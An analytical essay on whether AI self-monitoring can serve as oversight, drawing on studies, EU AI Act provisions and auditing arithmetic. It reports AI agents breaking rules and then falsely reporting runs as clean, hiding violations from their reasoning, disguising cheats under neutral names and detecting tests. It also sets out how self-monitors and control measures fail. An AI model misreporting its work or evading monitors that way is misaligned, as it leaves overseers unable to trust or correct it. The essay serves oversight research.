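Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 12 runs out of 100, admits it in five of them, and never confesses falsely. It will report the other 95 runs as clean, and seven of those reports will be wrong. The chance that a run contains a violation is therefore 12% before the agent is asked and about 7% if it reports the run as clean. A clean report is useful evidence, but it is far from enough to show that the agent followed the rules.

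Reading a model's written reasoning often did not reveal its violations. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its violations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Researchers have also counted how often agents running on open-weight models gave false reports at the end of a job after breaking a rule (*Unfinished-Bench*, 2026; *The Agent Knew*, 2026).

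| Model family | False reports in *Unfinished-Bench* | False reports in *The Agent Knew* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 16 of 40 | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 16 of 40 | 7% |
| Muse | 12 of 19 | 71% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 46% |

Qwen looks honest in one study and unreliable in the other, while Gemma looks much better in the second than in the first. Ten runs is a small sample, but a model that misreported 46% of the time would produce no false reports in ten runs only about once in 500 attempts. The results probably differ because the studies used different tasks and defined false reports differently. A developer's claim that its model "reports violations 95% of the time" may therefore hold only for the test the developer used.

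*Unfinished-Bench* also found that models that broke rules more often tended to disclose it less often. Self-reports may therefore be least useful for the models that most need checking.

Some reports mislead without being plainly false. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents that had cheated often mentioned the relevant part of their code under a neutral name, such as a "compatibility value", without saying that it broke the specification. A tester who counts this as an admission will record a much higher rate of admissions than one who doesn't.

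Asking a model about its general habits is no more reliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually handle their own mistakes, and 96.4% of the answers were that they openly admit them. When researchers watched the models correct themselves, the models openly admitted the mistake in only 22.9% of cases.

Newer models have not clearly improved. In OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) adds that extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduce these omissions.

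### Training models to confess

Most of these models had no special training in reporting on themselves, so their failures do not prove that self-reports must be unreliable. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each main answer. The training rewarded honest confessions regardless of how well the model had done the task, so admitting a shortcut did not reduce its reward for the answer. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) says the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. But the model confesses in the same conversation as it acts, where Khullar's team found self-attribution bias, so the training has to overcome that bias.

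*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that a little training in honesty can carry over to much harder situations. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal and instructions to conceal that goal.

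The answers received an F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and has a maximum of 1. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal and scored 0. The retrained version scored 0.98 and falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

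The retrained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before, so the training made it more honest without making it behave better. The test was also easier than some real cases because the goals were written in the model's instructions, and the model only had to reveal what it had read. A bad habit that a model picked up in training may be harder for it to describe.

Dietz and colleagues tested habits of that kind in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented quirks, such as mentioning countries' populations for no reason, and to deny doing so. Dietz's team added a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model answers. The team then switches them on, and the model reviews its answer in the role of an honest critic.

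| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Good answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

This is the best evidence that a model can judge its own work better than an outsider can. The ordinary Llama had no information about the invented quirks, while the trained reviewer could use what the model had learned. But the ordinary Llama had not been trained as a reviewer, the team trained each version only once, and these figures come from the best of several prompts.

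Half the answers in that test were bad, which also makes the reviewer look more useful than it might be in practice. If only 100 answers in 10,000 were bad, the trained reviewer would catch about 97 of them, but it would also flag about 465 of the 9,900 good ones. Only about one flag in six would be right, and people would still have to pick out the false alarms.

Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested three ways of questioning models trained to have hidden quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly with the question. A comparison model with no planted quirk gave a detailed, sinister-sounding confession, the contents of which were largely determined by the question's wording. A confession is a good reason to examine the logs, but proof has to come from the logs.

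It is unclear how far these gains have reached the models people use. The institute's July findings came after all three training studies, but the institute did not state in its analysis whether any of the five models had received such training.

### How to test a self-monitor

A careful tester starts with actions that the model itself produced in the kind of work it will do. These actions should include failures, which the tester must identify by running the code or having people read the logs. A collection of other models' mistakes takes less work to assemble, but a test that uses it can miss self-attribution bias completely.

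The model then rates each action twice, once in the format the company plans to use and once in a fresh conversation that doesn't name the author. If the model is more lenient in the company's format, the company should switch to fresh conversations. A model from another developer should rate the same actions, and people should first review the cases where the two models disagree.

Testers who question a model about its own behaviour should decide in advance whether a vague description counts as an admission, try several wordings, and include runs where nothing went wrong to measure the rate of false admissions. A model may also behave well during a test but not afterwards, since it may detect that it is being tested.

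People also need to check a random sample of the actions that every monitor approved, because two models can make the same mistake. If they check 100 approved actions and find no violations, the true violation rate among all approved actions could be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking 300 and finding none would lower that limit to about 1%. For an agent with 10,000 approved actions a day, that could still mean about 100 missed violations daily.

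## Deciding whether self-monitoring counts as oversight

A self-monitor that passed all these tests and missed almost nothing would make an AI system safer, but it still might not count as oversight. The distinction matters because a company that advertises "continuous oversight" may only mean that its model rates its own work, and a regulator who accepts that description may not have anyone else check the system.

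### The argument against

1. An overseer needs independence, power and accountability to the people affected.
2. A model that checks its own actions is not independent of itself. It has only the power that a company lends it, and the people affected cannot question or replace it.
3. A self-monitor is therefore a safeguard, and someone still has to oversee it.

This argument does not depend on how accurate the monitor is. An AI system's built-in monitor may catch more problems than an outside overseer does, but only the overseer can stop a deployment over a problem the monitor was not designed to detect. The overseer also checks whether the monitor works.

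A company could challenge the claim about power by connecting the monitor to a program that blocks every action the monitor rates as dangerous. The monitor would then have real power over each action, but the company could disconnect the program when it blocked too much profitable work. Independence is also hard to add. Reviewing actions in a fresh conversation largely avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, but the reviewer still has the same training and owner as the model it reviews.

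If applied strictly, the argument would also rule out many human overseers. For example, a senior radiologist who audits a hospital's AI tool works for the hospital, which can overrule her. But she also owes duties to a professional regulator, and she can refuse an instruction, report the hospital or testify in court. The hospital did not give her that independence and cannot take it away, whereas a company controls everything its self-monitor can do.

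### Judging one's own case

Courts have long held that nobody may judge their own case, even if they would judge it fairly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham. The Lords then considered the dispute themselves and also found for the company.

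The comparison fits the company better than its model, because the company profits from a clean record and the model owns no shares. But the rule exists because outsiders who see only the word "approved" cannot tell a sound judgement from a biased one, and that reason applies to both.

The chemical industry has a longer record of companies checking themselves. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers set up Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments that at first required no outside certification. King and Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other firms. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but in a separate study they estimated that it cut accidents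 by more than two-thirds.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution harms the neighbours. If AI companies respond to similar incentives, self-monitoring should work better against an agent that deletes files belonging to the company using it than against one that unfairly rejects job applicants.

### The case for self-monitoring

People cannot read everything that AI agents do. If an agent takes a million actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. Some actions, such as sending a payment, are also hard to reverse by the time anyone reads about them.

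Testing the agent beforehand does not remove the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford. The paper concludes that people need to supervise running agents more closely. The same facts are also a reason to use self-monitoring, because only software can keep up with every step.

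A model may also have information that no outsider can see, as the specially trained reviewer in the study by Dietz and colleagues did.

Finally, human reviewers often defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong less often, but rarer errors could also make readers less watchful.

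In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how companies automate a job because a machine does it better, then ask a person to make sure that the machine does it well. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", as quoted in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

These are good reasons to use self-monitors, and a company that relied on tired reviewers instead might cause more harm, but they do not make the monitor an overseer. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much harm it prevents, which favours an accurate monitor. However, they also define oversight as a human activity that technology may support. On that definition, a self-monitor is a tool for the people who oversee the system.

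### What Article 14 requires of people

The EU's AI Act also assigns oversight to people. The amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. A self-monitor alone cannot meet that requirement. The table lists what the overseers must be able to do, with questions someone could ask an employer about a hiring tool. The questions about training and alternatives come from *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

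| Overseers must be able to | Question for the employer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Which kinds of CV does the tool rank badly? |
| Stay aware that people over-rely on such systems | Does the screen show alternatives or a single answer? |
| Interpret the output correctly | How did you train recruiters to read the scores? |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | How often did recruiters reverse a rejection last year? |
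| Stop the system safely | Who can switch it off today? |

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the authorities.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum.

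Article 14 does not require overseers to be independent of the deployer, so an employer can use its own staff, and it does not say what share of errors they must catch. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under draft European Commission guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. But Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that it is much easier for a regulator to verify that a company assigned and trained someone than to verify whether that person would overturn a wrong answer.

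### Whether people can do it

Reviewers can fail in ways other than deference. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

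The professionals followed both equally, but not closely. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI clearly preferred that person. The discriminatory advice still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Unlike these professionals, the radiologists trusted the machine too much, but both groups failed to separate good advice from bad.

Agents make review harder because their mistakes can look like finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. A better display may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made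 them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Employers can also make review useless. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help unemployed people received. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for issuing debt notices quickly rather than accurately.

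People sometimes correct machines. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County after a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare the scores with information from the original calls. By contrast, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The article calls for the law to require tests of human overseers.

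A hospital or employer could mix known errors into ordinary work and measure how many its reviewers catch. Such tests would be useful because most experiments use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes.

### Letting the model filter and outsiders decide

A middle position is to have the model review its own actions while people keep authority over the system. The self-monitor rates every action, and staff examine the ones it flags. Outsiders sample the unflagged actions, set the threshold for flagging, and can stop the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) supports this division of work, arguing that an overseer must be able to intervene but need not take part in every decision.

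Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in 12 is right. Reviewing them at two minutes each would keep about 45 people busy all day, which is far less work than reading everything. The staff might still become careless after seeing so many false alarms.

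The 100 misses are harder to find. A randomly chosen unflagged action has a chance of 100/989,110, or about 0.000101, of being one of them. The chance that *n* such actions include no misses is roughly (1 − 0.000101)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, an outside auditor needs that figure to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000101) ≈ 30,000

Checking about 30,000 actions at two minutes each would take 125 people a day. The auditor could instead check 1,000 actions a day for a month, if the agent and its work stayed about the same. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful action. An auditor who recognised only half would need to check about 60,000 actions.

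Finding one miss shows only that the monitor is imperfect. A sample of 30,000 would contain three misses on average, and an auditor who found exactly three could conclude only that the daily total of misses was probably between 20 and 290.

An auditor can estimate the catch rate with less work by planting known harmful actions. If the monitor catches 270 out of 300, its catch rate for that kind of action is about 90%, give or take 3 points. But planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones, and the model may detect the test, so the auditor still needs some random samples.

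Outsiders should set the threshold for flagging actions because a less sensitive monitor saves the company work but lets through more harm, most of which other people may suffer. Suppose the company adjusts the monitor so that it catches 70% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Flags fall to about 1,700 a day, which saves the work of 38 reviewers, but the number of harmful actions it misses rises from 100 to 300 a day.

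The power to stop the system works best when the rule for using it is agreed in advance. For example, the auditor might pause the agent whenever a sample of 30,000 contains eight or more misses. With 100 misses a day, a sample would reach that limit by chance about 1% of the time. If the company secretly changed the threshold and misses rose to 300 a day, a single sample would trigger a pause about two-thirds of the time.

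In this arrangement the auditor is the overseer, and the monitor is one of the auditor's tools. It works only if the auditor draws the sample from complete logs that the company cannot edit, and if the agent cannot block the pause. The AI Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, similarly calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that a system cannot override.

Sampling has one large drawback because it finds harm only after it happens. Only the self-monitor in this arrangement can check every action in time to prevent harm.

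### Who checks the second monitor?

A company might answer the argument against self-monitoring by adding a second AI model to check the first. Critics reply that someone then has to check the second model, and any third model added to do that.

The reply is too pessimistic about accuracy. If a second monitor also catches 90% of harmful actions and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it will catch 90 of the 100 misses. If both monitors tend to miss the same actions, it may catch none. Bauer accounts for this overlap by giving the chance of proving that an AI failed as θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the chance with a fully separate checker, ξ is how far the two systems share an underlying model, and κ is the share of errors that such systems have in common. If θ₀ is 0.9, κ is 0.5 and both systems use the same model (ξ = 1), the chance falls from 90% to 45%.

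The critics are right about authority. A company that runs ten monitors can switch off all ten, so adding monitors never produces an overseer.

Human institutions face the same problem and handle it with a series of imperfect checkers. After the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board, Congress supervises the commission, and voters can replace members of Congress. Voters know less about accounting than the auditors do, but the series can end with them because they are among the people bad audits harm.

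Facts can also make another checker unnecessary. For example, the bank's records show whether a payment reached the wrong account, so nobody needs a third model's opinion.

### What a model's support for oversight is worth

A model's statement that it supports human oversight is very little evidence of what it will do. Developers train models to express such support, so a model that would evade its controls may make the same statement as one that would not.

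Suppose an auditor at first thinks a model is equally likely to respect its controls or evade them. If 99% of models that respect their controls would write that they support oversight, and 95% of models that evade their controls would write the same, the statement raises the chance that the model respects its controls only from 50% to 51% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95)). A statement opposing oversight would be much more informative, lowering the chance to 17% (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05)). These percentages are invented, but the same imbalance arises whenever nearly every model gives the approved answer.

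A model's behaviour is better evidence than anything it writes about oversight, particularly when obeying the rules makes a task harder. An auditor can check whether an agent leaves its logging on when switching it off would save time, or stops halfway through a job when told to. The models in the AI Security Institute's tests broke explicit rules without being prompted to.

A party that sincerely supports oversight still needs an overseer, because it can be honestly mistaken. A surgeon who welcomes hospital inspections, for example, may still use a badly sterilised instrument without knowing it.

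A model's criticism of its oversight can be more useful than its approval. If a model reports that the logs omit one of its tools, an engineer can check the logs without trusting the model.
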